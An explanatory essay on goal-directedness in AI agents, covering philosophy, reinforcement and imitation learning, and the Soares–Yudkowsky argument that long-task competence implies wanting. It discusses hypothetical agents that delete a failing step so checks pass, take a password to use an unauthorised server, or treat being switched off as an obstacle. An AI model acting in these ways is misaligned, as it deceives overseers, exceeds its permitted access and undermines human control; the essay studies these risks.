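# Why it is hard to train AI agents that pursue goals through unexpected obstacles

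## What it means to pursue a goal despite obstacles

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts until a task ends. Chess programs, warehouse robots, and language models that edit software or operate computers for people are all agents in this sense. Something usually goes wrong on all but the shortest tasks, and a useful agent has to find another way to reach the goal. Developers cannot cover every possible problem in training, so the agent also has to handle problems it was not trained on. It can fail by giving up, by losing track of what it was doing, or by forcing its way past a barrier that someone put there for a reason.

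In the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James distinguished pursuing a goal from merely moving toward something. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they stay pressed against the card, even though a small detour around the edge would bring them to the magnet. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way around. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", while the path can change without limit. He also compared air bubbles, which stay at the top of an upturned jar of water, with a frog in the same jar, which swims up for air, meets the glass, and searches until it escapes by diving down and out under the rim.

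Romeo and the frog show two abilities. *Persistence* is continuing toward the same goal after a setback, and *flexibility* is changing the means when the present means fail. The filings show a kind of persistence but no flexibility. An agent can also have flexibility without persistence. If it switches to a different task whenever it hits trouble, it readily changes what it does but will not reach any particular goal.

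James wanted a criterion of mind, whereas the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel wanted a criterion of goal-directedness that didn't refer to minds. In *Goal-directed processes in biology* (1977), he rejected the view that goal-directedness always requires an intention because, as Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), that view excludes inanimate systems and organisms without beliefs. Nagel looked at how a system behaves and how its parts work together. *Goal-directed systems and the good*, by the philosopher Mark Bedau, sets out Nagel's two conditions. A system is *plastic* with respect to some state if it can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it adjusts when something inside or outside it threatens to keep it from that state. The standard example is the water in mammalian blood, which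 stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it into the blood at rates that vary with the concentration.

Nagel's persistence and plasticity do not exactly match persistence and flexibility as used here. His persistence already includes some adjustment, and his plasticity is broader than flexibility, which begins only once something has failed. A system can be plastic without ever abandoning a plan. For example, *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) mentions a homing torpedo that finds the target ship whether it starts from the south or from the west.

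### Four hard cases

If a window is opened in winter, a thermostat keeps the furnace burning longer until the room is warm again. By Nagel's two conditions, the thermostat has a goal, but so does a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom from wherever it is pushed. Nagel tried to exclude the marble by adding a condition that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that the value of one leaves the others free. Bedau responded with a series of pendulums that meet this condition but seem no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, so two independent variables govern it. Another has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so two independent forces pull it back to its resting point. Bedau concluded that an account that leaves out value altogether cannot distinguish systems that have goals from those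 that don't.

Lee and McShea treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and measure it, which is more useful to anyone building an agent than looking for a dividing line. They define persistence as how much more likely than chance a thing is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by comparing the length of its path, as the starting distance grows, with the path of something that heads straight to the goal. On this view the thermostat can still count as having a goal, but it has only one means of reaching it. When the oil runs out, it keeps switching on a furnace that cannot burn, much as the filings stay against the card. But Lee and McShea's measure of persistence does not distinguish between kinds of disturbance, and the kind is what one most wants to know about an unforeseen obstacle.

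The second case is a script. A programmer writes a few lines that download a file and, if the download fails, wait ten seconds and try again, up to five times. This makes the script persistent in a small way, and adding a line that switches to another server after the fifth failure makes it look flexible too. James discusses an experiment with the same ambiguity. When acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, it often uses the left. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose, reasoning that a mere mechanism would have kept moving the stump. But the frog may have been like the script, with the second response already there and triggered by the failure of the first. Telling the two explanations apart requires an obstacle that nobody prepared for, and the script stops at such an obstacle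 once it has tried every response on its list.

Habits are harder to distinguish from the pursuit of a goal. A commuter whose office has moved may drive to the old one out of habit. His habit copes well with rain and roadworks, and it would score well on any measure that took the old office to be the goal. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* takes a similar case from infancy, the "A-not-B error", as its case study. An infant who has found a toy in one place several times reaches for that place again, even after watching someone hide the toy elsewhere. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose account Okasha discusses alongside Nagel's, held that a goal-directed process stops once it attains its end. That rule identifies activities that continue after their purpose is served, but it doesn't identify the commuter's habit, because he does stop when he reaches the old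 office. Until the office moved, an observer couldn't tell whether he was following a routine or pursuing a goal.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares uses wanting "in the behaviorist sense" to mean bringing about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He counts a chess program that wins from many positions as having a limited form of this wanting, though the program does nothing if someone tips the board over.

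The essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances on the way. Such a system can withstand only some kinds of disturbance. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom after a shove, but it won't roll there if someone turns it into a cube. If the system also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball may still get there even when a barrier blocks the slope. The chess program's basin consists of legal positions, and it can withstand only disturbances that arrive as legal moves. Because it can't observe the floor or pick pieces up from it, its failure is better explained by its lack of any means outside the game than by a lack of persistence.

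### An agent at work

Suppose an engineer tells a *language-model agent*, a language model that runs in a loop with tools, to repair a program that crashes every night. Its tools are a shell for typing commands and an editor for files. The agent reads the error log, finds that the program needs a newer version of a library, and enters the command to install it. The command fails because the package server, the machine from which the company's computers download libraries, is offline.

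The agent can then try again in a minute, search the disk for a copy of the library from an earlier installation, rewrite the program to work with the old version, or report that the repair has to wait. It can also delete the step that crashes, so that the program finishes every night without doing its job, or take a password from a configuration file and fetch the library from a server it has no permission to use. In the shell, all of these look similar because each is a few lines of text.

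Researchers describe this agent and the chess program with the same terms. The *state* is the full condition of the agent's surroundings at a given moment, including every file, every running process, and whether the package server is up. An *action* is whatever the agent does to change or inspect those surroundings, which for this agent means running a command. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. In symbols, π(a | o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action a after the observations o₁ to oₜ. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to end, and a *trajectory* is the record of that attempt. The *reward* is the numerical score the agent's actions receive in training, for instance 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it does not.

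Chess is a *fully observed* environment, because the position and some record of earlier moves contain everything that bears on the next move. The software agent works in a *partly observed* environment. When it gets a message that the connection timed out, it can't tell from the message whether the server is restarting or the administrators have switched it off on purpose. To choose well, the agent needs a *world model*, which is a way of predicting what its actions will lead to.

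Training shapes the policy. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing, including a good deal by people dealing with a package server that was down. In *imitation learning*, the agent learns to copy the recorded actions of a demonstrator, such as a programmer at work. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent makes its own attempts, and training makes the actions in higher-reward attempts more likely. Language-model agents commonly go through all three, whereas many agents for games and robots have started reinforcement learning from an untrained network.

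When a trained agent fails, it is often unclear whether it lacked the ability to do better or didn't fully use the ability it had. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the share of moves that were optimal when language-model agents walked through grid worlds toward a goal. The share fell as the grids grew and the obstacles became denser. The agents may have pursued the goal less strongly, or the route may have been harder to work out. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities, on a scale where 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random behaviour. In the paper's block-stacking tasks, an agent that measures blocks badly will build a poor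 tower but may still score 1. By the same reasoning, a software agent that retries for an hour because it knows of no other route lacks ability, while one that knows about the copy on the disk and quits anyway lacks persistence.

Such scores depend on choices that the experimenters make beforehand. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), for example, represents goals as reward functions and uses different procedures to generate sets of policies, some more goal-directed than others. A policy's score is its probability under the more goal-directed procedure divided by its probability under the less goal-directed one, so the score may change if the procedures do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this objection to behavioural measures in general, and adds that looking for goals inside the network doesn't avoid the problem, since someone still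 has to decide what the internal states mean. The objection seems strongest where the goal itself is in doubt, as with the marble or the commuter. It seems weaker for the failing program, because the engineer has stated the goal and so made the assumption explicit.

### Three kinds of obstacle

How much one can learn from an agent's success depends on which obstacles the agent had encountered before. Obstacles can be roughly divided into those encountered in training, new variants of those, and new kinds of obstacles.

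Suppose that during training the package server occasionally failed to respond for a few seconds, and a second attempt worked. If the same thing happens in use, the agent has met the obstacle before, and it may be doing no more than the retry script does, with its list of remedies stored in a network instead of a file. If the outage instead lasts all day and the error message is worded differently, the agent faces a new variant of the obstacle. The remedies it learned still apply in outline, but it has to recognise the situation and extend them further than training ever required.

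The term *unforeseen obstacle* is best reserved for obstacles that are new in kind, meaning that neither the designers nor the training situations anticipated them. Suppose every server outage in training was an accident, and the agent learned to get around it by searching the disk for a copy of the library. Now suppose the security team has taken the server down because an intruder planted malicious code in the library, and the copy on the disk contains the same code. The agent sees the same timeout as in training, but searching the disk now does harm.

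Both the day-long outage and the security shutdown are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. The line between the two cases is vague and depends on the agent's history as well as on the obstacle. The same outage can be routine for one agent and entirely new to another, and there is no agreed measure of how far a situation is from everything in training. Pretraining makes it even harder to tell the two apart. If a model was trained on millions of pages about computers, that data may include an account of just such a shutdown, and an outsider cannot easily find out whether it does.

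A grid game from early 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) criticize most tests of language-model agents for assuming a "clean interface", with stable rules, reliable tools and one explicit objective. Their game breaks these assumptions. The agent sees only the five-by-five window of squares around it, and must collect three key fragments and leave by a door before it runs out of steps. Hazards spread as it moves. Conditions shift every 25 steps, a teleport can move the agent every 50, and its abilities change every 100, so that moves fail more often or looking around carries a larger penalty.

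Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested five models. Four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, finished between 34 and 50 per cent of episodes on a six-by-six grid and between 26 and 38 per cent on a ten-by-ten one. The fifth, Qwen3, almost never finished. They also emphasise that the best model changed with the size of the grid, but the evidence for this is thin, because they ran only fifty episodes per size and the top two models on the smallest grid were one episode apart. The low success rates are more solid, but every disturbance was switched on at once, so they don't show how much of the difficulty came from the changes and how much from the narrow view. It is also unclear whether a spreading hazard is a new kind of problem for a model that has read about many grid games, or just another variant. And the game's log includes an entry for an environment shift, so some of the changes are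 stated explicitly, whereas the agent at the package server gets only a timeout.

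## How rewarding success teaches an agent to get around obstacles

A list of prepared responses eventually runs out, as the retry script's does. Reinforcement learning may teach an agent to get around obstacles without anyone having to describe how. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The reward depends on whether the agent reaches the goal, whatever route it takes.
2. During training, the agent runs into many different setbacks.
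3. Attempts in which it gets past them earn more reward than attempts in which it doesn't.
4. Training strengthens whatever in the agent produced the higher-reward attempts.

If all four are true, training makes the agent more persistent and more flexible, even though nobody rewarded either trait directly. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes AI companies as betting on this argument at a very large scale. They train models on huge numbers of tasks whose results a program can check, and hope the models will learn a general ability to make progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

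Rewarding only the outcome works if the check accurately tests for that outcome. If the check for the crashing program is only that it finishes without an error, an agent that deletes the crashing step earns full reward. Even a perfect check of the result gives the same score to an agent that finds a copy of the library on the disk and one that takes a password to download it.

Some setbacks are the agent's own mistakes, and training produces plenty of those without extra work. Others, such as server outages, happen in training only if the designers build them into the environment. The designers must also be able to reset the environment and run it thousands of times in parallel. According to the essay on Patel's site, this is one reason models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding, since a shop would block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. A lost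 court case or a failed business is even harder to replay.

Success after a setback can earn more reward only if it happens at least occasionally. The agent must already have some chance of finding a remedy and enough time left to carry it out, and there must be no easier way to get the same reward.

The claim that training strengthens "whatever produced" the good attempts is the vaguest of the four. "Whatever produced" them could be a general habit of looking for alternatives or only a habit of searching the disk after a timeout, and both habits may produce the same attempts in training. The arithmetic of the update makes the claim somewhat more precise.

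### A worked example

Many developers train language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and training compares each attempt with the others. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the formula for the *advantage* Aᵢ of attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

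Suppose the agent tries to repair the program eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then changes the network to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the change small, training ignores any further gain once an attempt's probability has moved outside a set range in one update, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model.

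A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer in its group. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had succeeded, each would have received only +0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group.

The same advantage applies to everything in an attempt, including its wrong turns. If the agent wasted an hour on retries before it found the copy on the disk, the update makes the retries more likely too. Comparing attempts within the group partly corrects for this, as Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) explain in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. In their analysis, the net push toward any feature that an attempt may contain is proportional to the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that contain it.

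In the example, suppose that both successes and one of the six failures included a search of the disk. The advantages of those three attempts add up to about +2.9, so searching the disk becomes more likely. If one success and five failures included an hour of retries, their advantages add up to about −1.2, so retrying for an hour becomes less likely even though one success included it. A simpler method, *rejection fine-tuning*, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate its successes in full, so it would reinforce the retries. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way kept producing many invalid steps, while those trained with GRPO produced few.

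GRPO can thus reinforce useful behaviour without anyone labelling the useful steps, but only on average, and only when the behaviour varies between attempts in a group. If an action occurs in every attempt, successful or not, training makes it neither more nor less likely overall.

### Why copying demonstrations does this less well

Suppose the agent instead learns by imitation, from recordings of the engineer making a hundred repairs. If she is good at her job, the recordings contain few mistakes and few examples of recovering from one. The agent will still make mistakes. If it overwrites a configuration file that she never touched, it is in a state that no recording covers, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

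Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how badly such errors can compound. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the total cost that one can expect from policy π. Let ε be the probability that the copier chooses differently from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Until its first mistake, the copier meets only states that the demonstrator would also have met, so the chance that the first mistake falls on a particular step is at most the error rate at that step. Over the whole task these rates add up to Tε. After the mistake, the worst possible outcome is a cost of 1 on every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. Multiplying the two gives

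J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where π* is the demonstrator's policy. With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the copier makes a mistake in roughly one episode out of ten, and the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10. (If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about half that, because the average mistake comes halfway through.) For 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

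The natural remedy is to let the copier make mistakes during training and show it what to do next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The copier first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then acts by itself. The demonstrator says what she would have done in each state the copier reached, and her answers are added to the training data. The copier then trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. DAgger did better than the earlier methods in a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.*

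To see why this changes the bound, imagine that the copier acts for the first few steps and the demonstrator then takes over. Letting the copier act for one step longer changes only a single choice. If the copier chooses what the demonstrator would have chosen, the cost stays the same. Otherwise the cost rises by at most u, defined as the most that one wrong action can add when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now let ε be the error rate on the states that the copier itself visits. Each extra step under the copier's control then adds at most uε on average, and extending its control from none of the steps to all T of them gives

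J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

For the same 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1u. If the demonstrator can repair any slip for a cost of 3, the bound is 0.3 instead of 10. If one slip can ruin everything that follows, u may be as high as 100, and the bound is 10 again. Correction therefore helps more when mistakes are easier to repair. The comparison also slightly favours DAgger because it assumes the same error rate for both methods, and 0.001 is harder to achieve in the states a copier reaches through its own mistakes than in those a demonstrator visits.

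Reinforcement learning has the same advantage over plain imitation, since the agent practises in states that it reached by its own actions. It also doesn't need a demonstrator to explain how to recover each time something goes wrong, but the agent has to discover how to do so itself.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the case against plain imitation is weaker than the T² bound suggests. They study training with the *logarithmic loss*, the usual loss for language models, which penalises the copier more when it gave the demonstrator's action a lower probability. They show that the copier's shortfall is at most on the order of R log|Π| / n, where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R is the range of the total reward in an episode. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 and the length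 of the task, T, does not appear in the bound. If every step can earn up to 1, R is T and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes a per-step error rate as given and covers the worst policy with that rate. Foster and colleagues analyse how well the copier predicts whole demonstrations, and a policy that predicts them well is not the worst one. When they trained copiers of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. They also prove that, without further assumptions, DAgger-style correction can't beat plain imitation with this loss, though they expect it often does in practice.

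However, their result requires that the demonstrator's policy be among the candidates and that one set of parameters serve all steps. The simplest version of the bound also requires a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state. The software engineer probably breaks the first condition. A colleague may have told her that the server is down for maintenance, and a policy that sees only the terminal can't reproduce choices based on that. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which she made the recordings. If the package server never failed while she was recording, neither bound applies to the copier's behavior when it does.

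In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model with a search tool on the same 200 questions, one by imitation of expert trajectories and the other by reinforcement learning with GRPO. They tested the models on 100 questions that need two searches, where the second search depends on what the first one finds, such as a question about the nationality of a film's director. Given 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 of them at least once, the imitation-trained model 73 and the RL-trained model 81. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model never solved, and the imitation-trained model solved one that the RL-trained model never solved. Zhai and colleagues built the expert trajectories from the dataset's own annotations of the relevant facts, so few of them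 probably showed a search going wrong.

The improvement over the original model is less certain than the gap between the two trained models. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly answered five questions that the original had got wrong, and got one wrong that the original had answered correctly. On 100 maths problems unrelated to the training, it gained three and lost three, which gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

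### Checking and backtracking in language models

DeepSeek in effect ran a large test of the selection argument when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started with a pretrained model and used no demonstrations of reasoning. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

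It also began to check its own work more often. DeepSeek counted ten words that can signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "retry" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

Growing persistence may not explain all of this. The list also includes "but" and "however", and the answers became much longer, which raises any count of words. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, around when "wait" became common. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) adds that a bias in GRPO can make incorrect answers progressively longer, so length alone is poor evidence of careful work.

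A better sign is that the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, used fewer than 7,000 *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek reports that the model learned to backtrack and explore alternatives when its first attempts failed. An older model, GPT-4o, gained less from starting afresh many times. When it answered each AIME problem 64 times and the most common answer counted, its score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts can't build on one another, though the two models also differ in many other ways. The setbacks here were also all errors in the model's own reasoning, rather than changes or failures outside it.

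The same training doesn't always produce these habits. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same reinforcement learning, but Qwen ended at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30.

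Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four habits: checking intermediate results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before the training. To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers trained Llama on example solutions that contained them before repeating the reinforcement learning. With examples of backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. With examples of the same length filled with placeholder text, it stayed at 30 to 35 per cent, so length alone wasn't enough.

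Their most informative experiment used examples in which the habits were right but the answers were wrong. These helped Llama just as much as examples with correct answers. Llama evidently needed examples of abandoning a failed approach, and could then learn when to do so through reinforcement learning. When the examples contained all four habits, the training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. This supports the selection argument, but it also shows how much depends on the starting model, because reward can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks. The evidence comes from small models and one arithmetic game, so the four habits may not be the ones that matter for an agent working in a terminal.

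### New abilities or old ones used more often

Reinforcement learning might only strengthen behaviour that already occurs, rather than create anything new. Researchers test this by giving the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, many attempts at a problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before the training and right afterwards. The base model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, so in these cases the training had made an occasional success dependable.

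Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much has to change for this to happen. They had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. Apparently the base model could write most of a solution itself once the trained model had chosen a few of the tokens, and the choices needed depended on the particular problem.

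If training mainly teaches a model when to use each habit, the mix of training tasks should affect which habits become common. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds this in models that can reason either forwards or backwards. After reinforcement learning, the share of forward reasoning closely matched the share of training problems that suited it. In the same way, an agent might come to rely on retrying if nearly all the outages it met in training ended after a retry.

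Abdulsalam and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that training can also teach a model something new. They trained a small model from scratch on puzzles that involve shortening a string of letters by known rules, so that they could check every step. They then gave it puzzles whose step-by-step solution was too long for the space allowed, in effect blocking the ordinary route. Reinforcement learning led the model to merge steps. For instance, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. A pretrained language model that simplified logic circuits showed the same pattern.

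*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It argues that reinforcement learning creates complex abilities by making their simple parts more reliable. If a solution needs ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole solution succeeds about one time in three. The agent has learned no new steps, but in practice it can do something it couldn't do before. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly says new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what the base model can already do. It is harder to train an agent to overcome an obstacle that requires a step it never takes, because there is no small probability to raise.

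*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question of obstacles, and it casts doubt on the idea that training improves each step. The researchers put a small language model and its GRPO-trained version in the same situations and compared their next actions. One task was FrozenLake, a grid game where the value of every move can be calculated exactly, and the other was programming over several turns. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8 per cent of situations in the game and 46.8 per cent in programming. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, those figures rose to 65.7 and 67.3 per cent. When both models continued from the same error, the trained model finished 51.3 per cent of games and 38.5 per cent of programming tasks, compared with 38.6 and 22.9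 per cent for the base model.

So the training had improved what the selection argument predicts, although the inserted errors were single wrong moves in familiar tasks, which are quite different from unforeseen obstacles. But during training on the programming tasks, success over whole episodes rose while the average quality of single steps fell. Rewarding the outcome may explain this, since an episode with a repaired mistake earns as much reward as one without mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed. They warn that this matters most where actions are irreversible, as in financial or database operations, because the agent may have no chance to repair its mistake. Rewarding each move by its exact value reduced the problem in FrozenLake, but that value can rarely be calculated outside such games. Varying the number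 of turns during training also helped, and does not require this calculation.

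## Whether success at long tasks amounts to wanting something

An agent that can recover from many kinds of setback keeps reaching the same result, so from the outside it seems to want that result. In November 2023 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are closely linked. Critics had pointed out that language models showed little sign of having desires, and asked when the people who had expected AI agents with goals would change their minds. Soares answered that the models of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

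The argument can be set out in three premises:

1. A long task takes place in a large and surprising world that the agent sees only in part, so nobody can plan it in full beforehand.
2. The agent will therefore succeed reliably only if it gets around each surprise and then turns back toward the same target.
3. An agent that keeps returning to one target in this way wants it "in the behaviorist sense".

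It follows that an agent that succeeds reliably at long tasks wants something, at least to some degree. The third premise is a definition, and Soares leaves open whether the agent feels anything. He illustrates the definition with a blender, an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might say it of a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, even if they knew nothing about its insides.

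Soares adds two claims that don't follow from these premises. One is that the agent may want something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans pursued good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, which at the time went together with having descendants. An alien watching early humans might have thought they were aiming to pass on their genes, until birth control showed they weren't. Soares expects an AI to end up wanting a similar mix of things that accompanied success in training, though he admits to giving even less argument for this than for the rest. The other claim is that an agent good at removing obstacles to its target will treat a person who tries to switch it off as another obstacle to remove.

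Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online summary of the relevant chapter, *Resources for Chapter 3*, is more cautious than Soares's 2023 essay. The essay called it a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without wanting anything. The summary says only that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to" make them want things.

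A supplement to the same chapter, *The Road to Wanting*, describes how wanting could arise by small steps. It starts with a thermostat that will run the heater forever because its thermometer has stuck at 67°F. The next example is a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, and comes out to fetch it. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp learned after two or three rounds to pull the cricket straight in.

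The second wasp behaves more as if she has a purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares think selection favours each small step toward behaviour like hers, because a strategy that works against more obstacles is more useful even when it falls far short of human planning. An animal or machine at the far end of this progression predicts the results of its actions and searches for those that lead to its goal. But they concede that the second wasp may only have had an extra rule for skipping a step, the same doubt that arose with the headless frog. An agent can get past many obstacles with a long enough list of rules, so the argument depends on the first premise, that the world will produce surprises the list doesn't cover.

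### Whether someone else could do the planning

An *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, would be one way to avoid the conclusion. A commenter on Soares's essay imagined asking one to design a fusion power plant and give instructions for buying the materials and managing the project. People would carry out the plan, and the oracle wouldn't need to want anything.

Soares had already answered this in an earlier comment. Suppose a research project consists of 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and the right next experiment depends on all the results so far. A complete plan would have to cover 3²⁰ sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion. A surprising result may also force the researcher to rethink the theory, and whoever writes the plan in advance has to do that rethinking for every result that might occur, including the ones that never will. Even in chess, nobody can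 write down at the start what to play in every possible game. The plan "do the experiment and work out what the result means" is far shorter, but it requires a reasoner running throughout the project.

An oracle asked for such a plan would therefore fail, recommend running a reasoner, or need to be shown each new observation so it could recommend one action at a time. Soares thinks calling the system an "oracle" is then falsely reassuring, because people have to worry about the reasoner that acts in real time.

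Some commenters accepted all this and still thought a model could succeed at long tasks without wanting anything. A person can ask the model at each step which action would now best serve the goal, and the model only has to answer well. Training can also proceed step by step. If the objective will take six months, a human could review each hour of the agent's work and rate how promising the actions look, without ever rewarding the model for the final outcome. The model then seems likelier to learn to take actions that a reviewer approves of than to care what the world is like in six months. The commenter who proposed this compared it to a company, where an employee who doesn't care about the long run can still serve long-term goals because a manager keeps redirecting him.

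This objection does not refute the three premises, because the system as a whole still returns to one target after each surprise. But the target is now held by the manager, or by the program that repeatedly prompts the model with the question, and people can read and change that part. This difference matters a lot for concerns about shutdown.

The arrangement probably reduces performance, as its proponent acknowledged. A reviewer judging an hour's work will often misjudge what would have worked best. In the case of the failing program, if the engineer had to approve every command, she would have to work out for herself whether the security team had taken the server down on purpose. Another commenter expected that as problems grow more complicated, developers will let the system handle more of the obstacles because doing so is more efficient. The companies that train models on the outcomes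 of long tasks are already moving that way.

### Whether getting around obstacles is enough

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, objected to the third premise. If someone asks a language model how to achieve X, it proposes a method, and if they report an obstacle, it proposes a way around it. With suitable tools, it will often achieve X. By Soares's definition such a model already wants X, so it is hard to see why he also said that language models show little wanting. Yet the same model will work toward Y if the prompt asks for Y, whereas the usual arguments that AI is dangerous assume that people can't choose what an AI wants and can't test it properly. Christiano argued that Soares's definition makes wanting nearly automatic for any system that completes long tasks, while the alarming consequences come from a stronger kind of wanting.

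One defender of Soares accepted the example. In his view, suitably prompted models do want things to some degree, and later systems will do so to a greater degree. He thought that whether people can see and control those wants should be argued separately. He agreed that a system would be very safe if its wants stayed visible and followed the prompt, but he doubted that they would stay visible once developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

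Another commenter remarked that he could devise a plan for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it, since his only goal would be to answer the question. The reply was that people who answer a question probably do so because it serves other goals of theirs, and that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have other goals too. Soares concludes only that a successful agent has some target, which need not be the one it is currently working on. This reading is faithful to the essay, but it makes the conclusion rather weak, because an operator who knows only that an agent wants something can predict very little about what it will do next.

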